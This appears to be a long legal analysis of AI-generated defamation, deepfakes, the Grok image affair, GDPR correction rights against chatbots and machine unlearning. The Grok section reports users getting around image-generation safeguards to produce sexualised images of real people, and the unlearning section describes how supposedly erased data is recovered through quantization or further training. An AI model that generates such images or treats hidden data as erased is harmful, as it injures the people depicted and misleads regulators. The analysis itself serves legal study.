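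The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected this defence in a judgment published by the claimant, the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW. The court called the chatbot a technical tool and its answers the clinic's own commercial conduct. The judges noted, as evidence of the clinic's control, that it had easily stopped the false answers after the complaint by adding a new instruction and a filter for the German word for "specialist". They did not decide whether the clinic would be responsible if a user had provoked a false answer with leading questions. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and the ruling was not final as of June 2026, according to CMS's *Germany* (2026).

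In the Frankfurt case, doctors complained about a sentence in a Google AI overview that suggested surgeons sever part of the penis during an enlargement operation. The court found that the next lines made clear that surgeons cut only the ligaments. It accepted that a false overview could unlawfully obstruct other businesses, given Google's dominant position. Reports differ on whose statement the court considered the overview to be. PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI overview lawsuit* interprets the decision as rejecting the defence that overviews are third-party information, while heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* reports that the judges left the point open. Either way, the doctors lost because the overview as a whole was not misleading enough.

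### The conflicting view from Berlin

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court described AI Overviews very differently. A perfume company had objected that Google named its brands when users asked for cheap imitations. Under EU trade mark law, the company had to show that Google was using the brands in its own commercial communication.

LG Berlin II (2026) held that the AI Overviews at issue were not Google's own statements. In its view, an ordinary user recognises an AI Overview as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to write its own content. The court also found that Google had no decisive influence over the answer, which depended on what other people had published and how well it matched the question. Advertisements for imitations above some overviews did not change the result.

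The cases can partly be reconciled. The Berlin case concerned summaries of pages that did compare the perfumes, whereas in the Munich case the AI had invented a connection. Mentioning a brand is also different from using it to sell one's own goods. But the courts disagree about how ordinary users understand the same product and how much control Google has over it.

The Munich court has the better argument on control. Google chooses the model, the instructions and the filters, even though it does not choose each sentence, and the Hamm case shows how effective a filter can be. The Berlin description fits an accurate summary with clear sources much better than an invented accusation. Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach, partly because broad liability could lead companies to block too much. Treating only unsupported statements as the operator's own would reduce that risk, since companies could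 still summarise existing critical reports.

### Serious harm and publication in other countries

In England, Australia, Canada and Ireland, a defamation claimant does not normally have to prove that a statement is false or that the publisher was at fault. The defendant must prove it is true or establish another defence. Walters would therefore have avoided some of the problems that defeated his claim in Georgia, but would have faced others.

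In England, the Defamation Act 2013 requires claimants to show serious harm to their reputation, which for a business means serious financial loss. When the French engineer Bruno Lachaux sued British newspapers, the UK Supreme Court held in 2019 that claimants must prove a publication's actual or likely effect and cannot rely only on how damaging its words sound. The court still found serious harm, partly because many people had read the articles. A claim over a chatbot answer seen by one sceptical user would be much weaker. In England, the Munich publishers would also have needed evidence of serious financial loss, which the German court did not require.

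Most of Australia has had a similar test since 2021. Two years later Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire near Melbourne, learned that ChatGPT was falsely describing him as having been convicted in a bribery scandal, when he had reported the bribes to the authorities. His lawyers sent OpenAI a formal notice in March 2023, a step that Australian law requires before a defamation suit. Hood dropped the matter in early 2024 because of the likely cost of suing, after a newer version of ChatGPT had stopped producing the false claim. No court decided whether OpenAI had published the statement or how much harm the statement had done.

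In 2022 Australia's High Court held that Google had not published a newspaper article about the lawyer George Defteros merely by linking to it. Canada's Supreme Court took a similar view of hyperlinks in 2011. Google could not rely on either decision so easily if its own summary contained the accusation.

In two disputes, one in Canada and one in Ireland, the statements were more public than in Hood's. In December 2025 a First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after a Google summary wrongly described him as a sex offender. The cancellation is unusually clear evidence that somebody read the statement and acted on it. In Ireland, the broadcaster Dave Fanning sued Microsoft and the website BNN Breaking after Microsoft's news portal showed his photograph with a BNN story about another man's trial for sexual misconduct. BNN used AI to produce articles, so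 in this case one company made the mistake and another displayed it.

In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The case did not involve defamation, but the tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares the decision with the one in Hamm and reports signs that judges will treat chatbot statements like any other content on a company's website.

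### Injunctions and damages

The German claimants got their orders quickly. Campact got its order seven weeks after Grok's post, and the publishers got theirs about four months after the first search. Because of the First Amendment, American courts rarely ban a statement before a full decision that it is defamatory. Claimants there mostly seek money instead, and like Starbuck, they usually have to prove fault to get it.

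An injunction does not compensate the claimant for losses. If the Munich publishers had lost customers because of the overviews, they would need a separate claim for damages, which normally requires at least negligence under German law. For a business that has already lost contracts, as Wolf River Electric says it has, an injunction would come too late to repair most of the harm.

Fault can also matter if the false statement reappears. A German ban generally covers statements with essentially the same meaning, so Google could not avoid the Munich order by having its model paraphrase the accusation. But a court can impose the penalty only for a culpable violation. If an overview repeated the accusation despite Google's efforts to block it, the court would have to decide whether those efforts were good enough.

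## Generated pictures and voices of real people

Defamatory chatbot output is usually accidental, whereas a fake photograph or recording of a real person is normally made at the request of someone who knows the event never happened. That knowledge makes fault easier to prove against the person who made the fake, but finding that person can be difficult.

### How a generator produces a likeness

The face may already be in the training data. This works well for celebrities, whereas a little-known name mostly returns a stranger.

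Uploading a photograph removes that limit. The program converts the picture into numbers and gives them to the model with the user's instruction. Many editors can change only the clothes or the background by marking off that area and having the model repaint it, which leaves the rest of the photograph, including the person's real face, unchanged. A single picture from a social network is enough for this.

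A user who wants the same person in many poses can train an add-on file. The usual method, low-rank adaptation, leaves the model's own weights alone and learns a correction to them. For a table of weights W, the add-on stores two much narrower tables, B and A, and the program uses

W + BA

A weight matrix W with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns holds a million numbers. An add-on made of two smaller matrices, B (1,000 by 8) and A (8 by 1,000), holds only 16,000. The user trains the add-on on a handful of pictures of a person, captioned with an invented word, and the model comes to associate that word with the person's face. Anyone who downloads the file can then use the word in a prompt to generate pictures of that person.

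A program clones a voice by converting a recording, sometimes only a few seconds long, into an embedding vector that represents how the speaker sounds. A speech model then uses the vector to turn any text into speech in a matching voice.

### One fake photograph and four claims

Suppose somebody uploads a newspaper photographer's portrait of a teacher, uses an AI image generator to show her robbing a jewellery shop, and posts the picture with her name.

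**Defamation.** Whether a picture is defamatory depends on what a reasonable viewer would understand from it. A viewer who saw a realistic photograph of the teacher holding a gun in the shop would think she had robbed it. In an American court, she would usually have to prove only negligence because she is a private person, and whoever wrote the prompt knew that the robbery was invented. People who shared the picture because they believed it are harder to sue.

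A label can defeat a defamation claim only if viewers see it and it contradicts the accusation. Somebody can crop out a small "made with AI" mark. Viewers who read "AI reconstruction of Tuesday's robbery" would know that the picture is artificial but still take it as an accusation against the person shown.

Two actors from the soap opera *Neighbours* sued a newspaper for defamation after it showed their faces on bodies in pornographic poses. They lost in the House of Lords in 1995 because the article explained that the pictures came from a computer game, and the court assumed that an ordinary reader would read the text as well. That assumption suits newspapers better than social networks, where pictures can circulate without the accompanying text.

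Many American states also allow a claim for **false light**, which is publicity that gives a false and highly offensive impression of someone. The claim doesn't require damage to reputation, so it could cover a fake picture of the teacher marching for a cause she opposes. But the picture has to reach the public at large, and she may have to prove that whoever published it knew it gave a false impression or was reckless about whether it did. New York, Texas and Florida are among the states that do not recognise the claim.

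German law can reach a similar result through the right of personality. In 2005 the Constitutional Court sided with Ron Sommer, the former head of Deutsche Telekom, over a satirical montage that put his head on another man's body. Readers could tell it was a montage, but the magazine had also subtly changed the proportions of his face. The court held that freedom of expression did not protect this hidden change. Image generators often alter faces slightly, so even an obviously satirical AI image could lead to legal trouble in Germany if the alteration made the person look worse.

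**The right of publicity** lets people control the commercial use of their name, face or voice. It would probably not help the teacher, because the person who posted the picture was spreading a rumour, not selling anything. If an alarm company used the picture in an advertisement, she would have a strong claim, whether or not the picture was labelled.

Performers rely on the right of publicity partly because copyright does not protect a voice. In 1988 the Ninth Circuit let Bette Midler sue Ford over a commercial in which another singer imitated her voice. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York let two voice actors pursue publicity and consumer protection claims against Lovo, which they accused of selling clones of their voices. The judge dismissed their claim that the clones infringed copyright in their recordings, because that copyright covers the recorded sounds, not imitations of them.

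Copyright in the portrait normally belongs to the photographer or the newspaper, so the teacher cannot sue over it unless she acquires the rights. An edit that keeps the lighting, pose and camera angle copies the photographer's expression, even if the edit is labeled. She could ask the owner to send a takedown notice, which does not require proof that the robbery never happened. The claim is much weaker if the generator used only her features in a new scene, because copyright does not protect faces. If the likeness came from the training data, there may be no single photograph to compare it with.

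### Intimate images and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

These four claims are poorly suited to fake nude pictures. Colleagues who share such a picture may all know it is fake, which weakens a defamation claim but does not make the picture less humiliating.

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, made it a federal crime, under certain conditions, to knowingly publish an intimate picture of an identifiable person without consent. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the picture shows an adult and three if it shows a minor. The Act also covers generated and altered pictures that a reasonable person could not distinguish from authentic ones. Somebody might therefore argue that the Act doesn't cover a picture prominently labelled as generated or altered, though that would be a strange result given the Act's purpose.

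Since 19 May 2026, platforms that mainly host users' posts have also had to offer a way to request removal. According to Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)*, a request must contain a signature, enough information to find the picture, a good-faith statement that it appeared without consent, and contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the picture and must make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies that it knows of. A cropped version may not count as identical, so the victim may have to report it separately.

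The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the deadline and can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. In May 2026 it sent warning letters to a dozen websites. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), asking victims to report any platform that had not acted after 48 hours.

Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation object that the Act gives the person who posted a picture no right of reply. A platform facing a large penalty may delete whatever anyone reports, including lawful material. Supporters can answer that these pictures spread within hours and that few lawful posts resemble them. That answer is good for fake nudes but weaker for a news photograph of a naked protester, which the protester's opponents could report in bad faith.

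### The Grok image affair

In late 2025, the social network X built the image editor of its chatbot, Grok, into the site. Users could have Grok alter a picture from a stranger's post and then share the result on X (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). Many asked it to undress people. According to Computer Weekly, the research group AI Forensics examined posts from the last week of December and found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", 81% of whom appeared to be women.

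Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that users generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which used a sample to estimate how many sexualised images appeared to show children. It is not a legal finding about each image.

One of the women affected, Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, founded the website MuslimGirl.com. According to Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), her complaint alleges that users replied to a photograph of her in a hijab and that Grok publicly posted versions without the hijab and in lingerie. She also alleges that after she reported the pictures on about 2 January, X hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else. The 48-hour rule did not yet apply, and even now it might not cover most of these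 pictures, because the Act covers only nudity and sexual conduct, not bikinis or the removal of a hijab.

In mid-January X announced that it had stopped Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes. The change applied only where such pictures are illegal, according to Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*. RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* reports that X also limited the Grok account's image tools to paying subscribers. Virginia, which is now suing, says that people could still produce abusive images afterwards.

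Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January. Ofcom (2026), the British online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January and continued it after X announced the changes. Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of the company's global revenue, but it had not issued a notice of contravention when it answered a freedom of information request early in the year.

The European Commission's investigation under the Digital Services Act was also still open in December. The Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that X had to assess Grok whether it is part of X or a related system. Her argument is persuasive for an editing tool that worked inside users' posts.

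Grok's developer, xAI, has become part of SpaceX and has tried to shift responsibility to users. Moon (2026) reports in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* that xAI sued a man in July over sexualised images of adults and children. According to Techdirt, police have arrested several people for making abuse images with Grok, in some cases after reports from X. But deliberate misuse by customers does not show that the company's safeguards were adequate. A proposed class action alleges that xAI reused abusive outputs as training data, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*.

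Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX and X under consumer protection law on 23 November 2026, alleging that the companies misled people about their safeguards. Oregon also alleges that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice. The misrepresentation claims look promising because they concern what the companies told customers, so Section 230 and the First Amendment should be less of an obstacle. Virginia can seek up to $2,500 per wilful violation and Oregon up to $25,000, but the total depends on what a court counts as one violation. SpaceX referred reporters to a statement in which X's safety team said that users had deliberately got around the safeguards and that the company had since tightened them. Neither court has decided the claims.

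### New laws on likeness

Several governments have moved from punishing individual posts to regulating the tools, or to giving people a general right over their likeness.

| Law | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Publishing intimate images, including fakes; removal by platforms | In force; removal duty since 19 May 2026 |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Unauthorised use of a person's voice or likeness, and tools made mainly for that | In force since July 2024 |
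| EU AI Act, new ban | AI systems that make intimate images of people without consent, or child abuse material | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| Danish copyright amendment | Sharing realistic digital imitations of anyone | Bill introduced in October 2026 |
| US NO FAKES Act | Unauthorised digital replicas of a voice or likeness | Proposed |

The EU ban on AI "nudification" covers realistic images, video and audio, and requires explicit consent from the person shown. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (Faisal, 2026, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*). General-purpose generators need safeguards such as abuse detection (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). A day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular "nudification" sites were still accessible in the EU (NewsIreland.EU, 2026, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’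 but apps still online*). One day is too short to judge the ban, but sites run anonymously from outside Europe will be hard to fine.

Denmark's proposal is much broader, because it covers harmless imitations as well as sexual ones. Under the version announced in June 2025, people could demand removal and claim compensation without showing damage to their reputation, according to Axelsson's *Owning the Self*. The teacher could therefore have the robbery picture removed even if everybody knew it was fake. The start date was postponed from March to July 2026, and then postponed again. The culture minister now hopes the law will take effect around the turn of the year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026).

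The NO FAKES Act, which members of both parties reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, would create a similar federal right in the United States. People could license their digital replicas, and their heirs could keep the right for up to 70 years after death. Platforms would have to remove unauthorised replicas after receiving a notice.

### Free-speech objections

A right to stop realistic imitations could also stop a comedian from impersonating a minister. Both proposals make exceptions for satire and parody. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that the Danish exception does not apply if the imitation is misinformation that poses serious dangers to others. A question in the Folketinget, Denmark's parliament, raised the think tank Justitia's objection that Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation". Requiring serious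 danger narrows the rule, but platform moderators will have to apply it long before judges do.

Supporters of the Danish bill can point out that a notice under the Digital Services Act must already include a substantiated explanation of why the content is illegal, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026). The new right would give people a clear legal basis for that explanation, but it would not stop platforms from removing lawful satire out of caution.

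American laws must also comply with the First Amendment. The maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris challenged a California law against deceptive election deepfakes, and a federal judge struck it down in 2025. In July 2026 xAI sued to block Minnesota's ban on nudification technology. Mike Masnick of Techdirt strongly condemns such apps but considers the ban far too broad. Rules limited to sexual images of identifiable people are easier to defend because they restrict almost no political speech.

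The copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz supports protection against deepfakes but considers copyright the wrong framework, according to another question in the Folketinget (2025). Copyright traditionally helps people distribute works through licences and payment, whereas most victims of deepfakes want the pictures removed. Copyright law does give victims familiar takedown procedures. But if faces can be licensed, actors and models may have to sign away the digital use of theirs to get work.

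## How people can have false or unwanted personal data corrected or erased

Suppose an accountant in Lyon finds that a chatbot falsely says she was convicted of fraud. The GDPR lets her act against the company behind the chatbot without proving defamation. She can ask for a copy of the data the company holds about her and whatever it knows about their source. She can also ask it to correct inaccurate data and to erase data. The company normally has a month to reply. It can refuse erasure in some situations, for example where freedom of expression requires keeping the information, but that would be hard to argue for an invented conviction of a private person.

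### What the company can find

People struggle to find out what training data a developer holds about them because developers do not organize it by person. In June 2023, someone asked OpenAI for all the data about them that it had used for training, and later complained to the Dutch regulator, which passed the case to the Irish Data Protection Commission. According to the Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), OpenAI replied that it had no index linking its training texts to individuals. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but had found no match for this person's. It also promised to filter their verified data out of future training.

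This fuller answer came 16 months after the request. The complainant was still dissatisfied but did not respond to the regulator's last enquiry, so the Commission closed the case without deciding whether such a search is enough.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and three provincial privacy regulators examined OpenAI's procedures in more detail and published their findings in May 2026. The federal office reports that OpenAI gives access only to training data it can link to one person, mainly through an email address or telephone number. If someone has a common name and OpenAI can't make that link, it tells them only whether the name appears in the data. Even a perfect search might find nothing for the accountant, because the model may have invented the conviction.

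### Where a correction can be made

| Layer | What can change | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Source page | The site's owner can correct or delete it | Copies that developers have already collected |
| Training set | The developer can delete or mask her details | Weights trained on the old version |
| Weights | The developer can train the model further, or retrain it without her data | Traces that a different prompt brings out |
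| Retrieval index | The operator can drop the page or fetch a corrected one | The weights, and the page itself |
| Output filter | The operator can block her name or a single detail | Everything in the other layers |

If the accusation comes from a web page, she should start with that page, because every service that retrieves it will otherwise repeat the accusation. The AI company can stop using the page, but it cannot correct somebody else's website.

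OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that, for the other layers, it first verifies who is asking, then checks whether the model produces the statement and whether the statement is wrong. It may then try fine-tuning, a short extra round of training. If that fails, it adds the person's name to a blocklist. Filters then check prompts and outputs for the name, so ChatGPT doesn't answer questions about the person or mention them.

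OpenAI can now also prompt the model to search the web when a user asks about someone who has requested a correction. This should work well for people who have accurate pages about them online. It may work less well for people with hardly any online presence, because the search could return nothing useful, or an article about someone with the same name who was convicted of a crime. For public figures, OpenAI can block one detail and leave the rest, but it may refuse to delete information that is part of their public image. It generally identifies public figures by whether they have a Wikipedia page.

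Newer models should contain less personal data. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), OpenAI now masks names, telephone numbers and other details before training, though it still keeps the unmasked originals. It has also retired the two older models that the regulators investigated.

The federal commissioner accepted that these measures together give people an adequate way to request correction and deletion. British Columbia and Alberta considered the complaint unresolved because their laws require consent, and OpenAI cannot get it from everyone whose pages it has scraped. Canadian privacy statutes contain no explicit right to deletion, so the federal finding is a weak guide to European law.

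### Whether a probable sentence has to be accurate

The GDPR requires controllers to take "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify personal data that are inaccurate for the purpose they are used for. OpenAI warns in its terms that, "given the probabilistic nature of machine learning", outputs may not accurately reflect real people. noyb treats this warning as an admission that the product cannot comply with the law.

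An AI company can argue that its model has no record of the accountant as a criminal, that the model only computes which words are likely to come next, and that the company never promised those words would be true. The reference to purpose helps this argument a little, because nobody expects accuracy from a chatbot writing a short story. But a person who asks who the accountant is wants facts, and the service presents its answer as fact. An EDPB task force concluded in 2024 that users are likely to take such answers as accurate, and that warnings help but do not satisfy the accuracy duty.

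The Canadian regulators faulted OpenAI for never having measured how accurate its models were about people, and for not telling users clearly enough to check the models' answers. By that reasoning, a company that published its error rate and warned users prominently might comply even if some answers were false.

The EDPB's view is better for factual questions, since a company could otherwise avoid the duty by choosing an unreliable method. Not every hallucination is a breach under this view, because a controller only has to take reasonable steps. But what is reasonable changes once somebody has reported a particular falsehood and proved it wrong.

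### noyb's complaints in Austria and Norway

noyb has brought this dispute to regulators twice. In April 2024 it complained in Austria that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for an unnamed public figure. He was Max Schrems, noyb's founder, as he confirmed for Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024). OpenAI had answered that it could not correct the date and could only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. It also did not disclose where the date came from.

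The second complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT had described as the murderer of two of his sons. Holmen had complained to OpenAI and received a template reply. noyb (2025) asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output, fine-tune the model until it produced accurate results about him, and temporarily restrict the processing of his data. It also suggested a fine.

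Both cases ended up in Ireland. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, the authority in the country of a company's main European establishment leads cross-border cases, and OpenAI's is in Dublin. noyb tried to keep the Norwegian case out of Ireland by arguing that decisions about ChatGPT are made in the United States and that the Dublin office employs mostly sales and customer staff, but by the end of June 2025 the Irish Commission was the lead authority.

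The Austrian complaint reached an Irish complaint-handling unit in January 2025 and was still pending at the end of that year, according to noyb's public case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. noyb still listed Holmen's complaint as pending on 24 November 2026, 20 months after filing it. The murder story has since stopped appearing, so the regulator may eventually have to decide whether hiding an error through web search counts as correcting it.

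### The Italian fine

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted much faster. It temporarily banned ChatGPT in spring 2023, after a fault on 20 March had let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. The Garante found that OpenAI had violated GDPR duties, including those to have a legal basis, inform people, report data breaches and keep data accurate (Chiara, 2025).

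The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025, and Judge Damiana Colla annulled it on 18 March 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The one-stop-shop rule was again the problem, because OpenAI had no European establishment when the investigation began but had one in Ireland by the time of the fine. PPC Land's *How Europe’s AI privacy rules are being gamed* cites the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, who stress that the court decided only this jurisdictional point and never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR.

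The Garante's finding on accuracy therefore has no legal force, but no judge has rejected its reasoning either. The order was Europe's only final GDPR enforcement decision on generative AI, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), describes the annulment as procedural in form but a defeat on the merits in practice. A 20-month investigation gives a foreign company time to open an office in another member state, and the new lead authority may have to start again.

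### Training on public posts

A person's right to erasure also depends on whether the company could lawfully use the data. AI developers rarely ask for consent and usually rely on legitimate interest, a legal basis with three conditions. The company must have a lawful interest, it must need the data to pursue that interest, and the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's. People can object on grounds relating to their own situation, and the company must then stop using the data and erase it unless it has a compelling reason to continue.

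Meta relied on this basis when it announced in April 2025 that it would train its models on public posts and comments by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in Europe. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW applied for an injunction, which the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused on 23 May 2025. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), Meta had an economic interest in developing and marketing an AI product. Mondaq's *AI models may be trained with publicly available data from social networks* reports that the court took into account that Meta had announced its plans in 2024 and told users about their right to object. The court ruled for Meta even though the posts could include sensitive data and information about minors.

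Freshfields (2025), another law firm, finds the ruling convincing and consistent with the EDPB's opinion on AI models, but Germany's federal data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, called it "unbelievable", according to heise online's *Cologne ruling*. The decision came after a summary procedure and does not bind other courts. FAU's *Blogged* (2025), a summary of a blog post by the legal scholar Paulina Jo Pesch, reports serious concerns about how the Cologne court conducted the case.

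The right to object is most useful before training, when a company can leave social media posts out of the training data. It is also easier for users to object to the use of their own posts than for other people to object to posts about them. An accountant, for example, may not know that a former client has written about her.

### The Digital Omnibus

EU legislators may soon settle part of this dispute. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

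Their text would state expressly that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that the balancing test would remain and that people could object to any AI processing, whatever its legal basis. Sensitive data, such as health records, could be in training data only incidentally, and the European Commission's rule on removing them or keeping them out of outputs would remain in a similar form.

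That last rule would allow an output filter instead of erasure in some cases. The accountant might not benefit from it, because the GDPR deals with criminal convictions separately from special categories such as health and religion.

The member states dropped the Commission's plan to change the definition of personal data. They would instead treat data with coded names as non-personal for a recipient who cannot identify anyone, which would have much the same effect for many buyers of training data. They would also make it easier to refuse excessive access requests. noyb's *KI*, a statement on an earlier leaked draft, attacked that draft as "digital expropriation". None of this is law yet. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the member states' position, and the European Parliament expects to adopt its own in February 2027.

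### A false advertisement in Romania

Many platforms respond to complaints by saying that the user who posted the material is responsible. A judgment of the EU's Court of Justice has made that defence much weaker in data protection cases.

On 1 August 2018, someone used publi24.ro, a Romanian marketplace run by Russmedia Digital, to post an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. The advertisement included her photographs and telephone number, according to SCL's *ECJ rules online marketplaces are responsible for personal data in user ads* (2025). Russmedia removed it within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it. She won her case against Russmedia at first instance but lost on appeal, where the Romanian court treated the company as a mere host.

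The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on 2 December 2025 that Russmedia was a controller of the data in the advertisement, because the public could see the advertisement only through its marketplace. According to the Court's press release, *Data protection* (2025), the operator must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data before publishing them. It must then verify that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's explicit consent. If not, it must refuse the advertisement unless another exception in the GDPR applies. The operator cannot rely on the liability exemption for hosting services to avoid these duties.

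Wilson Sonsini's *CJEU rules on online marketplaces' liability for user content under the GDPR* (2025) describes the judgment as a departure from long-standing case law. A host's main duty had been to take content down after a complaint, and Russmedia's response within an hour would normally count as exemplary. LexBlog warns against drawing broad conclusions, since the case involved a severe breach of privacy and sensitive data on a marketplace. A social network might argue that it could not check every post this way.

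Under the ruling, a site that displays users' AI-generated pictures may have to check for fake sexual images of real people before publishing them, and cannot rely only on a complaint form. The Court also treated a false statement about the woman's sex life as sensitive personal data, which makes it harder for a chatbot operator to argue that an invented statement is not data about the person it names. The operator also has a weaker claim to be a host than Russmedia had, because no user wrote the statement.

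### Machine unlearning

Removing a record from a model's weights is a research problem known as machine unlearning, which aims to make the model behave as if it had never trained on that record. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that this is not currently feasible for its models. Each adjustment of the weights depends on all the earlier ones, and the company has no log of which text changed which weight.

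The exact method is to delete the record from the training data and retrain the model from the beginning. For a large model, this may cost many millions of dollars. *Machine Unlearning* (2021), by Bourtoule and colleagues, proposed a cheaper version. The developer divides the training data into separate parts, called shards, trains a small model on each, and combines the models' predictions. To remove a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

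With S shards and k requests spread at random, the expected share of the models that need retraining is

1 − (1 − 1/S)ᵏ

With 20 shards, one request affects 5% of the models, ten affect about 40%, and fifty affect about 92%, so splitting the data saves much less retraining when many people ask at once. Each small model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which is a serious disadvantage for a chatbot that needs as much text as possible.

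Approximate methods leave the finished model in place and adjust it. A common one reverses the usual training on the text to be forgotten. Its program looks for weights θ that minimise

L_keep(θ) − λ · L_forget(θ)

Both terms measure prediction error, as in ordinary training, the first on text that the model should still handle well and the second on the record to be removed. Because of the minus sign, the program raises the error on that record, and λ sets how strongly it does so. If λ is too small, the model still retains the record, and if it is too large, the model may lose related knowledge or produce nonsense. Other methods train the model to answer "I don't know", or alter the weights that seem most involved in producing a fact.

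An invented conviction is harder to remove because no training document contains it. The developer has to use the false sentence itself as the target, and training the model against the claim that an accountant committed fraud may not stop it from generating the claim that the same accountant committed embezzlement.

### Testing whether a model has forgotten

Asking a model for the information again is the simplest test of whether it has been erased, but also the weakest, because the weights may still contain information that the answers leave out. A better test compares the adjusted model with one trained without the data. Maini and colleagues built the TOFU benchmark (2024) to do this, with 200 fictitious authors and 20 questions about each. Since the authors do not exist, the researchers could train one model on all of them and another without the ones to be forgotten. An unlearning method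 succeeds if, after it is applied to the first model, a statistical test cannot distinguish the two. The methods they tested did poorly. Companies cannot easily run this comparison on a commercial model, because they would first have to train a second model without the data.

Testers can also try a membership inference attack, which looks for signs that a record was in the training data. If the model assigns a much higher probability to the accountant's old address than to similar addresses that weren't in the training data, some trace of it probably remains.

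In the hardest tests of unlearning, researchers try to recover the removed information, and recent results are discouraging. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) examined models after quantization, which rounds a model's weights so that it fits on cheaper hardware. Unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities left an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge in place before quantization and 83% after the weights were rounded to four bits. This is probably because these methods change each weight only slightly, so rounding can erase the change. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.42 to 0.44, rounding to one decimal place turns both values into 0.4.

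Further training can have a similar effect. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2025), Hu and colleagues trained supposedly cleaned models on small amounts of loosely related text. General information about Harry Potter was enough to make a model recite passages of the novels again. Liu and Mireshghallah's 2026 study of memorised books found the same weakness in the safeguards of commercial chatbots. When they trained models to expand plot summaries, the models reproduced long passages from books that were not in the new training material.

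These experiments mostly involve books, fictitious people or dangerous knowledge, and a private detail that appeared only once in the training data may be easier to remove. But a regulator should not treat personal data as erased just because the model no longer outputs it, particularly if customers can fine-tune the model or download its weights.

### Blocking a name

A filter is quicker and more predictable than unlearning. The operator can add a name within minutes, check that the filter works, and remove the name if the request turns out to be fraudulent. The filter also blocks accusations the model has not made yet, as long as they contain the name.

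Because a name filter is so simple, it can block accurate information and still miss false claims. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off its answers when it was about to write certain names, including that of Brian Hood, the Australian mayor whom it had falsely described as a convict. This blocked answers about other people called Brian Hood and accurate reports of how the mayor had exposed the bribery. A name filter may also miss a nickname, a misspelling or a description such as "the mayor of Hepburn Shire". Blocking only the false detail avoids some of this harm, but the filter then has to recognise the accusation in any wording.

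The best available result for the accountant is probably that the company corrects the retrieval sources, blocks the chatbot from repeating the false claim that she was convicted, and keeps her details out of the next model. The chatbot would then be accurate about her, but her data would not necessarily be erased in the strict sense. The Irish regulator has not yet decided whether that satisfies the GDPR.

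### Rights in the United States

The United States has no general federal right to correct or erase personal data. The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers companies that supply reports for decisions about jobs, loans and tenancies. If a background-check company reported the false conviction, the accountant could dispute it, and the company would usually have 30 days to investigate. The Act is unlikely to cover an ordinary chatbot.

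About twenty states have general privacy laws, and California's is among the strongest. California residents can ask larger businesses to show them their personal information, correct it or delete it. The right to deletion covers only information that a business collected from the person making the request, so it does not apply to an article that a developer scraped from a newspaper's site. The law also excludes much publicly available information.

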